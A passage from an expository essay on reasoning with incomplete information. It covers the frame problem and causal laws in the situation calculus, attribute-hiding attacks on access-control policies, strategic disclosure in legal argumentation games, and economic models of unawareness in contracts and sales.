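Suppose a robot drops an object, and its axioms imply that fragile objects break when it drops them, but don't specify whether this object is fragile. If the robot minimises change, it concludes without evidence that the object didn't break and therefore isn't fragile. Under Schubert's axiom, an object breaks only if the robot drops it. From this the robot can infer that walking and painting break nothing, but not whether the dropped object broke. A successor state axiom that lists "the robot drops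 it and it is fragile" as the cause of breaking would also leave this open.

In other cases, nobody can state the exact conditions. Schubert imagines a robot that goes to one of two adjacent windows. Its plan doesn't specify where it stops, so it may also end up next to the second window. Planners that leave every unmentioned fact unchanged would assume that it is still not next to the second window. This assumption could be dangerous if, as Schubert suggests, the first window has its blinds drawn, the second doesn't, and there is a sniper across the street. With explanation closure, the robot can come to be next to an object only by going to something that isn't remote from that object. The robot can therefore prove that it is still not next to a distant door, but it has to mark as questionable whether it is next to the second window.

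This boundary is better than one that treats every unlisted change as impossible, because the robot can tell what it cannot predict. The boundary still depends on the designer realising that going to one window can affect the robot's position relative to another.

### Proving that the bomb stays put

The story of R1, which pulled out a wagon to save its battery and brought the bomb along, is easy to write in this notation. Let Out(x,s) mean that x is outside the room. The designer lists pulling the wagon as a way to get the wagon and the battery out, but thinks of the bomb as something that moves only when someone carries it:

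Out(bomb,do(a,s)) ↔ a = carryOut(bomb) ∨ (Out(bomb,s) ∧ a ≠ carryIn(bomb))

The bomb starts inside the room, so Out(bomb,S₀) is false. The action a is pulling the wagon. The first alternative is false because pulling the wagon isn't the same action as carrying the bomb out, and the second is false because the bomb wasn't outside before. The right-hand side is therefore false, so the theory proves that the bomb is still in the room after the pull.

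This is worse than R1's original mistake, which was failing to draw a conclusion. With effect axioms alone, the theory wouldn't determine the bomb's position, and a cautious robot might look. Because of the designer's oversight, adding causal completeness lets the robot prove that the bomb won't move, so even a robot with a penalty for side effects would see nothing to avoid. Telling the robot that the bomb is on the wagon makes no difference, because the axiom for the bomb doesn't mention what the bomb is on.

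The designer could add "a is pulling the wagon, and the bomb is on it" to the causes in the axiom. That fixes this case, but the designer would need a similar addition for every other object that might be on the wagon, and for every other action that moves something with a load. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2003) gives a case where listing effects one by one is nearly hopeless. In a large C program, many pointers may refer to the same location in memory, and it is hard to work out everything that changes when the program alters one of them. Yet all the changes follow from the short principle that pointers to the same location have the same value.

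### Making the bomb come along

A general law seems to be the answer. The obvious one for the wagon is a state constraint, meaning a statement that has to be true in every situation:

On(x,wagon,s) ∧ Out(wagon,s) → Out(x,s)

If the designer adds this to the existing successor state axioms, it creates a contradiction. The wagon is out and the bomb is still on it, so the bomb must be out, but the bomb's axiom implies that it is still in the room. If the designer drops those axioms and minimises change instead, the shooting problem returns. In one minimal model the bomb comes out with the wagon, and in another it stays in the room because it falls off as the wagon leaves. Both models satisfy the constraint, and each has one change beyond the listed effects of pulling.

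The constraint doesn't say which fact is responsible for which. We know that moving a wagon moves its load, and that a load doesn't normally fall off in order to stay where it was. Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, adds this information by introducing a predicate for what is *caused* to be true. It can express direct effects, such as loading causing a gun to be loaded, and also connections between facts, such as a switch being up causing a lamp to be on. In Lin's later system, one such rule is that if a package is in a truck and the truck is at a location, this causes the package to be at that location too. The corresponding rule for the wagon is:

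Causes(On(x,y) ∧ Out(y), Out(x))

Lin's program turns such rules into successor state axioms. For each action, it first writes an equation that can refer to the situations both before and after the action. When the wagon is pulled, the bomb is outside after the pull if and only if it was outside before, or it is on the wagon after the pull and the wagon is outside after the pull. The program then eliminates the references to the later situation. The wagon is outside after the pull because that is the direct effect of pulling it. The bomb is on the wagon after the pull if and only if it was on it before, because pulling isn't listed as a way to remove it. The program can therefore derive that the bomb is outside after the pull if and only if it was on the wagon or already outside, without the designer having to think about the bomb in particular.

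Circular rules can allow changes that have no cause. Suppose each of two meshed gears causes the other to turn. The equations are then satisfied if both gears stand still, but also if both start turning for no reason, much as the gun unloaded itself. Soutchanski therefore allows dependencies between fluents only if the dependencies form no cycles.

Schubert reaches a similar result without a special notion of causing, by defining what it means for one object to carry another. An object carries its parts, anything in it, on it or held by it, and anything those things carry. Whatever an object carries is in the same place as the object. In Schubert's example, a robot picks up a blue box with a cup in it and walks to another location. The axioms imply that the cup has moved, that the box is still blue, and that a doormat elsewhere has not moved. If there was also a video camera at the robot's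 starting point, the axioms don't determine whether it moved, because it might be attached to the robot. R1 would have been much safer with a theory like this, because if it had known only that the bomb was in the room, it could not have proved that the bomb would stay there.

These laws cover many effects that nobody listed, but only if the theory's vocabulary can express them. Lin's program requires the designer to declare every fluent and give a finite list of the objects of each type, and it applies the rules only to those. If someone tapes the bomb to the underside of the wagon, and the only relation in the theory is "on", the rule doesn't apply and the theory again implies that the bomb stays in the room. If pulling the wagon jolts a trigger, the designer needs a fluent for the trigger before any rule can connect it to the pull. A law about loads also doesn't cover other kinds of effects,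 such as the wagon's wheels cutting through a cable on the floor.

### Fast answers from an incomplete list

Successor state axioms save the designer a great deal of writing, but they don't by themselves make reasoning fast. To find out whether the gun is loaded after a hundred actions, a program can work back through them one at a time until it reaches a question about S₀, even if 99 of them had nothing to do with guns. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separates the representational frame problem, which these axioms solve, from the inferential one of computing what persists. The inferential problem was the main motivation for the fluent calculus, another formalism for reasoning about actions. Researchers also found forms of minimisation that avoid the shooting problem. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, presents a form of circumscription that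 reduces to ordinary monotonic logic and handles indirect effects, uncertain outcomes, simultaneous actions and continuous change.

Schubert shows that a program can quickly determine which facts persist. The program stores each fact about what the robot is holding in a table, with the newest entry first, and assumes that the newest entry is still correct. This is the sleeping dog strategy, which many people regarded as a shortcut outside logic. Schubert proves that, for facts about holding, it gives exactly the answers that follow from the axioms, and that the average lookup time doesn't depend on the length of the plan. For other facts, the program uses the explanation closure axioms to check for actions that might have changed an entry, and marks the entry as questionable if it can't determine whether the entry is still correct.

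The proof assumes that the axioms are true. If nobody listed pulling the wagon as something that can move the bomb, the program looks up the bomb's last recorded position and concludes, almost instantly, that it is inside the room. Someone who studies wagons and bombs has to find the missing cause, and improving the lookup doesn't help with that. Schubert restricts the method to predictable worlds in which known agents cause everything of interest, with no meteor strikes or booby-trapped boxes, and acknowledges that there is no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents.

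## Withholding facts from a reasoner that treats silence as evidence

The designer who forgot that pulling the wagon moves the bomb made an honest mistake, but people can also leave facts out on purpose. A reasoner usually depends on other people for its facts, and some of them may want it to reach a particular conclusion. If it treats missing facts as false, they can mislead it without saying anything untrue.

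Let K be all the facts that bear on a question, K′ the part of K that reaches the reasoner, and Cn(K) everything the reasoner concludes from K. Ordinary deductive logic is monotonic, so:

If K′ ⊆ K, then Cn(K′) ⊆ Cn(K)

In valid deduction, whatever follows from some of the facts also follows from all of them. Someone who withholds a fact from a purely deductive reasoner can therefore keep it from reaching a conclusion, but can't make it reach one it wouldn't have reached with all the facts. To make it believe something false, they would have to tell it something false, because true premises yield only true conclusions.

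In nonmonotonic inference, adding a fact can invalidate a conclusion, so someone can lead a reasoner to that conclusion by withholding the fact. Suppose the owner of a rowboat with a cracked oar hires it out to someone who reasons by McCarthy's rule that a boat is usable unless something prevents it. The hirer will conclude that the boat is usable unless the owner mentions the crack. The hirer may know that oars can crack, but takes the owner's silence to mean that these haven't. If the hirer had insisted on a statement that the oars were sound, the owner would have had to lie or lose the hire.

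Monotonic logic alone does not prevent this if the agent acts on its failure to prove something. For example, a guard who admits everyone except those on a list of banned visitors will admit a banned visitor who tears out the page with their name, even if the guard reasons faultlessly from the list. Losing the page only removes the conclusion that the visitor is banned, but the guard treats the lack of that conclusion as permission to enter. The whole process from facts to action therefore has to be monotonic, including the final step from conclusions to action.

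### Getting in by leaving something out

Computer security has an exact version of the guard's problem. When all users are known in advance, a system can check a list of names to decide who may open a file. Systems open to strangers often use attribute-based access control, which grants or denies access based on attributes such as a person's role, employer or nationality. A request is a set of attributes with their values, which may come from several sources, including the person making the request.

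In *PTaCL*, Crampton and Morisset (2011) identified the attribute hiding attack, in which a user gets a more favorable decision by withholding some of their attributes. In their example, a company lets its employees read a confidential file unless they also work for a direct competitor. The system refuses someone whose request lists both employers, but grants the same person access if the request leaves out the competitor.

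Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, work through a similar case. An organisation sponsored by France and Austria doesn't let anyone review a document submitted by a person of the same nationality. For a document from an Austrian, one policy is to deny Austrians and allow everyone else. Another is to allow the French and deny everyone else. The two policies give these decisions:

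| Nationalities in the request | Deny Austrians, otherwise allow | Allow the French, otherwise deny |
|---|---|---|
| French | allow | allow |
| Austrian | deny | deny |
| French and Austrian | deny | allow |
| None given | allow or deny | allow or deny |

Under the first policy, a person with both nationalities can get in by leaving out the Austrian one. Once the request contains "French", the system treats the list of nationalities as complete and infers that the person isn't Austrian. Leaving out both nationalities doesn't work as well, because the system distinguishes a missing attribute from one with a different value. If the request gives no nationality, the system returns both decisions as possible, and a cautious system will then refuse.

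Griesmayer and Morisset call a policy resistant if nobody can gain access in this way. Let ⟦p⟧(q) be the set of decisions that policy p might return for request q. Then p is resistant if and only if, for all requests q and q′:

If q′ ⊆ q and ⟦p⟧(q′) = {allow}, then ⟦p⟧(q) = {allow}

The test is whether the system allows a partial request only when it would also have allowed the full one. The policy of allowing the French passes, but the policy of denying Austrians fails because it allows {French} and denies {French, Austrian}.

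A policy can pass this test and still be wrong, because resistance guarantees only that nobody gains access by hiding something. The policy of allowing the French, for example, admits people who are both French and Austrian, even when they declare both nationalities, although the organisation's rule forbids them to review the document.

The attributes may also be missing for innocent reasons. Griesmayer and Morisset mention transmission errors, expired certificates, and users who value their privacy or don't realise they should disclose something. A policy that isn't resistant may then grant access by mistake, so it is worth fixing even where nobody is trying to cheat.

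### What guarantees resistance

Crampton and Morisset give two sets of conditions that guarantee resistance. Both assume that the system grants access only when "allow" is the sole possible decision. Some systems instead grant access whenever "allow" is one of the possible decisions, and an Austrian could enter those under either policy by giving no nationality.

The first set of conditions concerns a policy's targets, which are tests such as "nationality is Austrian". A request can match a target, fail to match it, or lack the attribute needed to decide. A target is monotonic if removing information from a request either leaves the result of the test unchanged or makes it undecided. If all of a policy's targets are monotonic, removing information can add possible decisions but never eliminate any:

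If q′ ⊆ q, then ⟦p⟧(q) ⊆ ⟦p⟧(q′)

Resistance follows directly. If the partial request can only lead to "allow", the full request cannot lead to anything else.

Even a test for a single value isn't monotonic when an attribute can have several values. Removing "Austrian" from {French, Austrian} changes the result of the Austrian test from a match to a failure to match, not to undecided. Crampton and Morisset avoid this by assuming that whatever supplies an attribute returns all its values or none. Under that assumption, even the policy of denying Austrians is safe, because a person with two nationalities can't hide just one, and if they hide both, the system will refuse the request as inconclusive. Crampton and Morisset acknowledge that the assumption may not hold where there is little control over the servers that supply the attributes.

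The second set of conditions doesn't need this assumption. It ranks test results from lowest to highest as undecided, no match and match, and requires that removing information never raise the result. Tests for a single value meet this requirement, but a negated test such as "nationality is not Austrian" doesn't, since hiding a nationality can change the result from no match to match.

The policy must also avoid combining negation, which swaps "allow" and "deny", with deny-by-default, which turns "not applicable" into "deny". A policy can use either one alongside conjunction and still be resistant, but using both can create permission by default. Suppose a rule denies Austrians and doesn't apply to anyone else. For a request that lists only French nationality, the rule returns "not applicable". Negation leaves this unchanged, deny-by-default turns it into "deny", and a second negation turns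 that into "allow". Griesmayer and Morisset build the policy of denying Austrians this way. Its only target satisfies the second set's condition on targets, so its vulnerability comes from the combination of operations.

Monotonicity is sufficient for resistance but not necessary, because it restricts every change of decision, while resistance only rules out gaining access. For example, the rule that denies Austrians, without the operations that turn it into permission by default, isn't monotonic, because hiding Austrian nationality changes its decision from "deny" to "not applicable". It is still resistant because it never returns "allow".

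To find resistant policies that such conditions miss, Griesmayer and Morisset built ATRAP, a tool that searches for a request that gains access by omission and, if there is none, tries to construct a proof of resistance. Checking every request would be impractical, because with the 193 member states of the United Nations as possible nationalities, there are 2¹⁹³ sets of nationalities. But a policy treats all the values it doesn't mention alike, so checking the policy of denying Austrians takes only four requests: no nationality, Austrian, some other nationality, or both. It is also enough to test removing one item at a time, because if hiding several items gains access, the removal of a single item must at some point have turned a refusal into permission.

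ATRAP found that 252 of 300 randomly generated policies were resistant and that someone could exploit the other 48. Constructing proofs was harder. In one test, the tool proved resistance for all 957 resistant policies in a set of 1,000 very small ones, but for only 503 of the 861 resistant policies in a set of larger ones. Griesmayer and Morisset warn that random policies may not resemble those that organisations use, so these figures don't show how common the vulnerability is in practice.

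### Choosing what to disclose in a dispute

*Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) treats a legal dispute as a game in which two parties with opposite aims choose what to disclose. In its opening example, a prosecutor says that the accused's ID card was near the scene of a murder, and the accused replies that someone had stolen it. The prosecutor then claims that only the accused was near the scene. The accused claims to have been at "facility A" at the time. But nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so the prosecutor can now argue that the card wasn't stolen, and the accused would have done better not to mention the facility.

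In the game, a proponent tries to establish a claim and an opponent tries to prevent this. Each has private arguments, and both can use any argument that either has disclosed. They take turns disclosing more arguments, and a player loses if the disclosed arguments don't favor their side at the end of their turn. The arguments consist of rules that, like Reiter's default rules, give conclusions that contrary evidence can defeat.

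Suppose both players know the facts a, d and f, and the proponent wants to establish b. Their private rules are:

Proponent: a ⇒ b, d ⇒ c, c ⇒ b

Opponent: c ⇒ e, (e and f) ⇒ not b

If the proponent plays only a ⇒ b, this establishes b. The opponent has a rule against b, but it requires e, which requires c, and nothing disclosed so far supports c, so the proponent wins. If the proponent also plays the other two rules to give b further support, one of them, d ⇒ c, establishes c. The opponent can then derive e from c, and "not b" from e and f. Unless the proponent's rules rank above the opponent's, this prevents b from being established.

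The reverse happens if the private rules are:

Proponent: a ⇒ b, d ⇒ not c

Opponent: f ⇒ c, (d and c) ⇒ not b

Now if the proponent plays only a ⇒ b, the opponent can establish c from f and use it with d to argue for "not b". If the proponent plays both rules, d ⇒ not c conflicts with the opponent's f ⇒ c. Neither side can establish c, so the opponent's argument against b lacks a premise and b stands.

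In the second example, the proponent can hold back d ⇒ not c and still win if there is a later turn in which to play it. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, proves that in a version of the game that considers only which arguments attack which, playing more than is needed to get one's way on a given turn never does better than playing just enough, because the rest remains available for later. Full disclosure is therefore safer in the second example only if the proponent has a single chance to speak.

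The proponent's defence also depends on the standard of proof. It works if a disputed premise is discarded, which Governatori and colleagues associate with the preponderance of evidence. They associate proof beyond reasonable doubt with a stricter logic, in which doubt about a premise carries over to whatever depends on it. By their definitions, the opponent's unresolved argument for c would then keep b from being established, even after the proponent had disclosed everything.

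Each player must choose without seeing the other's private rules, so the proponent cannot tell which kind of game this is. For the judge, the problem is that the outcome may depend on what a player has hidden. In another of Governatori and colleagues' examples, the proponent wants argument A accepted and also holds C. The opponent holds B1, B2 and D. B1 defeats A, C defeats B1, D defeats C, and B2 defeats D. If a judge could see all five arguments, B2 would eliminate D, so C would eliminate B1 and A would stand. In normal play, the proponent opens with A, the opponent answers with B1, the proponent plays C, and the opponent wins with D. The opponent never discloses B2, so the judge rejects A, even though the full set of arguments supports it.

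The game permits this. Governatori and colleagues regard hiding arguments as an inherent part of adversarial dispute and reject the view that it is dishonest. They note that earlier work on a related game, in which everyone discloses at once, found honesty to be the best strategy only under very restrictive conditions.

### Does computational difficulty prevent corruption?

Deciding what to disclose can be hard even when judging the result is easy. Governatori and colleagues prove that finding a successful move is NP-complete in several logics where a computer can quickly work out what follows from the disclosed rules. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. A player with n private arguments can choose from 2ⁿ combinations of them to disclose.

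The proof translates a standard logical puzzle into a dispute. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that a long list of conditions holds. For each variable x, the player has one private rule that asserts x and another that asserts "not x". Public rules state which of these assertions satisfy each condition. If the player discloses both rules for a variable, they cancel out, so the player has to suppress at least one of them. The difficulty comes from choosing what to suppress, which amounts to solving the puzzle.

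Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, suggests that this kind of difficulty can discourage corruption. The players might be lawyers or programs acting for clients, and they might betray those clients or cheat on their behalf. Maher considers espionage, in which one player secretly learns the other's arguments, and collusion, in which the players agree in advance who will win and have to make the game look genuine. He calls a game resistant if exploiting the corruption is computationally harder than playing honestly. The idea comes from research on elections, where the difficulty of working out how to manipulate a vote may deter people from trying.

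Maher considers two ways of judging arguments. Under the more cautious one, the game is resistant to both collusion and espionage. Finding an honest move is NP-complete, whereas colluding to arrange a convincing sequence of moves for a chosen winner is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and a spy's problem of finding a strategy that wins against every reply is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that PSPACE-complete problems are harder still. Under the other way of judging, which allows several acceptable verdicts, the game is still resistant to espionage but not always to collusion. For example, if the proponent wants an argument accepted in every acceptable verdict, planning the collusion is no harder than finding an honest move.

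Maher later closed this gap by forbidding players to disclose more arguments than a move needs. In the example with five arguments, this would stop a bribed opponent from deliberately losing by playing B2 together with B1. But no set of fair rules can expose all collusion. Maher describes a game in which the opponent has two replies, one leading to a win and the other to a loss. Banning either reply would interfere with honest play, but if both are allowed, a bribed player who picks the losing reply looks just like an honest player who guessed wrong.

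The theorems are sound but offer much less protection than the word "resistant" suggests. They concern the worst case, the hardest disputes of a given size, and most disputes may be much easier. Governatori and colleagues acknowledge this and call for empirical comparisons and research on approximate methods. Small disputes are easy even in the worst case, because ten private arguments give 1,024 possible selections and twenty give about a million, which a computer can search quickly if each selection is quick to judge. ATRAP's search also takes exponential time in the worst case, yet it finished on all 300 random policies on an ordinary computer.

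Honest play is also hard in the worst case, but lawyers manage it every day. If honest players usually manage despite that difficulty, there is little reason to expect it to prevent dishonest play.

A spy also doesn't need a strategy that is certain to win. In the first set of rules above, a proponent who has seen the opponent's two rules will know not to disclose d ⇒ c. The spy can otherwise play as an honest player would, which the stolen information makes easier. Maher's result applies to perfect use of complete information, but cheating can help a player who falls far short of that.

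Even when the protection works, it protects clients from their representatives but does not help a judge who needs to know what the parties are hiding. The rule against unnecessary disclosure makes the judge's position worse, because it requires the opponent to withhold B2 from the judge.

### The price of resistance

A judge or a computer system can defend itself by refusing to draw favourable conclusions from silence, but this limits the rules it can apply. The organisation with the Austrian document wants to admit reviewers who are only French and refuse those who are also Austrian. No resistant policy can do this, because a policy that allows the request {French} must also allow {French, Austrian}. The organisation therefore has to admit reviewers with both nationalities or turn away all French reviewers.

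Crampton and Morisset (2012), in *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems*, prove more generally that if a policy language allows only monotonic policies, it cannot express every possible policy, except in trivial cases such as when no request contains less information than another. The policies it cannot express include those with exceptions that depend on something being absent, such as "allow the French unless they are also Austrian".

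The remaining policies are inconclusive more often. Suppose one part of a policy allows a request and another part doesn't apply to it. XACML, a standard language for access policies, can ignore the second part and allow the request. Crampton and Morisset's monotonic language returns no conclusive decision, so the system has to ask for more attributes or refuse. This also affects honest users, such as someone whose certificate has expired or who would rather not disclose an address. In an emergency, wrongly refusing access to a hospital record might do more harm than wrongly granting it.

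An agent that never treated the absence of a fact as evidence could do little, because it would face the qualification problem again, with no closure to solve it.

A more practical approach is to treat absence as evidence only where nobody with an interest in the outcome controls the information. The policy of denying Austrians is safe if the nationalities come from a register that always returns a complete list and that applicants cannot edit. If no such register exists, because each country records only its own citizens, the organisation could require a certificate from Austria that the applicant isn't Austrian. Applicants who left out the certificate would then be denied access, so an Austrian would have to forge one to get in. But someone has to issue and check these certificates, and the organisation has to think of each disqualifying fact before it can ask for proof that the fact doesn't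 hold.

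## Profiting from what another party has not thought of

People can also profit by not mentioning a fact that the other party has never thought of. The hirer of the rowboat knew that oars can crack and misread the owner's silence, but a hirer who had never thought about oars wouldn't read anything into it. Economists have studied this kind of unawareness mainly in sales and contracts, where one party often controls how much the other thinks about.

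### When silence counts as bad news

Suppose a restaurant has a hygiene rating from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and a meal there is worth $10 per point to a customer. The restaurant can display or hide its certificate, but can't forge one. It charges whatever the customer thinks the meal is worth. With no information about the rating, the customer would pay the average, $30.

Restaurants with a 4 or 5 display their certificates because they can then charge $40 or $50. The customer can then work out that a restaurant without a certificate on display has a 1, 2 or 3, which makes its meals worth $20 on average. A restaurant with a 3 therefore does better to display its certificate too. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, worth $15 on average, so a restaurant with a 2 displays its certificate as well. Any restaurant that still says nothing must have a 1, and the customer pays it $10. Economists call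 this process unravelling. It protects the customer because the customer treats silence as evidence of a fault, whereas the hirer of the rowboat treated it as evidence that there was none.

Unravelling happens only if the customer knows that ratings exist. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) models a restaurateur who knows about the rating and a customer who doesn't, and assumes that the customer's beliefs stay the same when the restaurateur says nothing. In the example above, such a customer still expects a meal worth $30. Restaurants with a 4 or 5 still disclose their rating, but those with a 1 or 2 say nothing and charge $30 for meals worth $10 and $20. The customer's estimate is correct on average across all restaurants but too high for the silent ones, so the customer loses an average of $6 a meal across the five ratings.

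*Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) shows more generally that disclosure unravels when everyone is aware of every attribute and cautious about what others might do, but may fail to unravel when someone is unaware of one. The protection can return quickly, though. As *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) points out, a person who learns of a new attribute can't ignore it and has to form some belief about its value. If one restaurant on the street advertises its 5, the customer has reason to wonder about the others.

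People are less sceptical than the theory requires, even when they know what the other side could tell them. In a laboratory game with 324 participants, about 95 per cent of senders who drew a 4 or a 5 disclosed it, but senders with lower numbers often hid them. Another experiment compared buyers who knew of both attributes of a product with buyers who were unaware of one. As predicted, information unravelled only when buyers knew of both, but not for the reason the theory gives. Buyers who were unaware of an attribute became confused when sellers naively mentioned it, so the result supports the theory only weakly.

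### Why an ordinary list of states cannot represent unawareness

Economists usually represent knowledge with a state space Ω, in which each state is a complete description of how the world might be. An event E is the set of states in which something is true, and K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) adds U(E), the set of states in which the person is unaware of E. One of its examples is someone who signs a contract to have a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the planned driveway.

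They impose three requirements. Someone who is unaware of the regulations doesn't know that they forbid the driveway, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it:

U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E))

He can't know that he is unaware of this particular thing, because knowing it would make him aware of it:

K(U(E)) = ∅

And he is unaware of being unaware of it:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E))

Economists' models also normally assume that people know whatever is true in every state, so K(Ω) = Ω. With that assumption, nobody can be unaware of anything. Suppose the homeowner is unaware of E. By the last requirement he is also unaware of U(E), so he doesn't know that he doesn't know U(E). But nobody ever knows U(E), which makes "he doesn't know U(E)" true in every state. The homeowner therefore fails to know something that is true in every state, and the model doesn't allow that:

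U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Weakening the assumption helps very little. Dekel and colleagues prove that if people need only recognise obvious truths about things they are aware of, such as "if it rains, it rains", then a person who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

The problem is that the economist and the homeowner describe the world with the same set of states, Ω. Every state in Ω specifies whether the regulations forbid the driveway, so a homeowner who reasons with Ω is already thinking about the regulations.

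Not everyone accepts that the theorem rules out standard models. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) argues that unawareness violates K(Ω) = Ω, so one can't use that assumption to refute the model, and proposes a revised version that avoids the result. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that an ordinary state space can represent two of them. Standard models may therefore still be adequate for some purposes, but a model of exploitation also has to represent what one party believes the other has failed to consider.

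### Spaces with more and less detail

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single state space with several, ordered by how much detail each can express. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, illustrates the idea with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce their value by $20 but has never thought of an innovation that might raise it by $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Each knows what the other is unaware of. If the two effects simply add up, the four spaces look like this:

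| What the space can express | Possible share values | Whose view it is |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | $80, $100 or $120 | The economist's |
| Lawsuit only | $80 or $100 | The owner's |
| Innovation only | $100 or $120 | The buyer's |
| Neither | $100 | The one each attributes to the other |

Each state in a detailed space has a simplified counterpart in the less detailed ones. For example, the state with a lawsuit and an innovation corresponds to "lawsuit" in the owner's space, where the innovation is neither true nor false. This blocks the impossibility proof, because "The owner doesn't know about the innovation" is true only in spaces that can express the innovation. The owner can therefore fail to know that statement while still knowing everything that is true in every state of the owner's own space.

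Suppose the buyer offers $100 a share. The owner expects the shares to be worth less than that on average and wants to sell, while the buyer expects them to be worth more and wants to buy. Neither finds the other's willingness suspicious, because each believes the other simply values the shares at $100. Both are trying to profit from what the other hasn't thought of, and whether each gains or loses depends on which event happens.

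### What employers leave out of contracts

Most of this research concerns contracts in which one party sets the terms and another does the work. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) considers a worker who doesn't realise that effort is something to choose. For example, she may keep her tools in good condition because she grew up doing so. Her employer can offer a flat wage without mentioning effort, or can specify the effort expected and use performance pay to motivate it. Performance pay is expensive because results depend partly on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will accept it only for higher average pay.

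Suppose the worker produces $100 a day by habit and accepts a flat $60, so the employer keeps $40. With performance pay she would produce $110 but want $75 on average. The employer would then keep only $35, so he stays quiet. If she produced only $80 by habit, the employer would keep $20 by staying quiet and would do better to raise the subject. Von Thadden and Zhao prove that, in general, the employer leaves the worker unaware if her default effort is close enough to the ideal level.

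Suppose some workers do know that effort is a choice, and the employer can't tell which ones. On a flat wage, these workers do as little as possible and produce $60, which leaves the employer no profit. If the employer has to offer everyone the same contract and a share s of workers are unaware, the average profit is $40 × s with the flat wage, compared with $35 with performance pay. Keeping quiet is then more profitable only if more than 87.5 per cent of workers are unaware.

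Von Thadden and Zhao let the employer offer a menu of contracts, which makes the calculation harder, but the pattern is similar. Contracts keep workers unaware when most of them already are, but spell everything out when only a few are unaware, which makes those few aware too. Each arrangement sustains itself until enough workers become aware. They suggest that the financial industry may have passed such a tipping point in the late 1980s or 1990s, when it moved to strong performance pay.

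The worker in this model correctly judges how well off the job will leave her, so she isn't a victim. Von Thadden and Zhao compare their model with a related one by Gabaix and Laibson, in which customers do worse. If enough customers don't think about add-ons, firms hide the add-on prices, and those customers pay more than they expected.

A worker can also lose by being unaware of events. Auster (2012), in *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*, imagines a firm's owner who is hiring a manager and knows that one of the firm's products may prove harmful and have to be recalled. The manager has never thought of this. The owner can leave recalls unmentioned and write the contract so that the manager gets the minimum payment if one happens. Leaving attitudes to risk aside, suppose the manager wants $100,000, the contract appears to pay that, and the minimum is zero. If the chance of a recall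 is 10 per cent, the contract is worth only $90,000, and the owner saves $10,000 by not mentioning it. If the chance is 1 per cent, the owner saves only $1,000.

The owner also has a reason to mention the recall. If good management makes a recall much less likely, a recall is strong evidence of bad management, and tying pay to it is a cheap way to motivate the manager. Auster finds that the owner's best contract therefore mentions events that are improbable but reveal a lot about effort. It leaves out probable events that have little to do with effort, and these cost an unaware manager the most.

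Competition can lead employers to reveal events that managers have not thought of. Once employers have bid their profits down far enough, one of them can capture the whole market by revealing another event in a better contract. Auster's model always has an equilibrium in which managers learn of every event, and with enough competing employers it is the only symmetric one.

### Hiding the options in the middle

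Sometimes the party doing the work knows more than the other. In Auster and Pavoni (2023), *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, an expert chooses which options to reveal. The other party then decides which of those to permit, and the expert picks a permitted one after learning what the situation requires.

Suppose a director approves a list of laptops from which a procurement manager will buy. The manager always prefers a somewhat more expensive machine than the director would. If the director knew the whole market, the list would include everything up to $1,500. The manager presents only the machines that cost up to $1,200 and one that costs $2,000. The director must choose between a list that is inadequate for demanding jobs and one that includes the $2,000 laptop. If demanding jobs are common enough, the director approves the $2,000 laptop, but would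 have left it off the list if the manager had also presented the $1,500 machines. Auster and Pavoni identify conditions under which an expert gains by revealing extreme options and hiding moderate ones.

The director can't solve this by listing forbidden laptops instead of permitted ones, because the manager could then buy any laptop the director hadn't thought to forbid. The director could instead let the manager propose additions once the job is known. Auster and Pavoni find conditions under which this always benefits the director if the manager's initial disclosure stays the same. But it can give the manager a reason to reveal less at the start.

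In related work, they collected reports from about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Less knowledgeable investors said they were offered fewer products, and perceived those products as more extreme. This fits the model, although an adviser might also offer fewer products to keep things simple, and a novice may see an ordinary product as extreme.

### Why nobody mentions the cheaper supplier

Whether anyone corrects a buyer's oversight depends on what the buyer has overlooked. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who doesn't know a supplier's costs and hasn't thought of some of the possible costs. The supplier can point these out before the buyer offers a menu of contracts.

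Suppose a government department thinks that a unit costs either $8 or $10 to make. A supplier whose cost is $13 will get no acceptable offer unless it explains that costs can be that high. Francetich and Schipper prove that every supplier with an overlooked high cost has an incentive to reveal that such a cost is possible. If there are only three possible costs, the $8 and $10 suppliers also want the department to know about the $13 one, because they look better by comparison and earn more. With more than three, cheaper suppliers may not want the department to know, since it may shift its attention to expensive suppliers and stop designing contracts for some of the cheaper ones.

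If the department has overlooked the possibility of a $5 cost, no supplier will mention it. A $5 supplier can accept a contract meant for an $8 supplier and make at least $3 a unit, so it has no reason to prompt a tougher offer. The $8 and $10 suppliers keep quiet because they would look expensive by comparison. A department that asks its supplier what the department has overlooked will therefore hear only about reasons to pay more.

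Other suppliers may help if the buyer can get them to compete. Francetich and Schipper describe a procedure by Pram and Schipper in which a mediator shares with everyone the possibilities each bidder has thought of, then lets the bidders revise their reports until nobody wants to add anything. In procurement, the procedure is an auction, and by its end everyone is aware of every possibility that any bidder had thought of.

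### Offers that are too good to be true

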